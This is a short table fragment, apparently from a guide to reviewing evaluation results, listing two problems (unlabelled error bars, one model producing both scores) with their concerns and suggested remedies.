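| The error bars have no label | They may show one standard error | A label and an interval for the difference |
| The same model produced both scores | The scores share a source of error | Ratings from a second model or from people |
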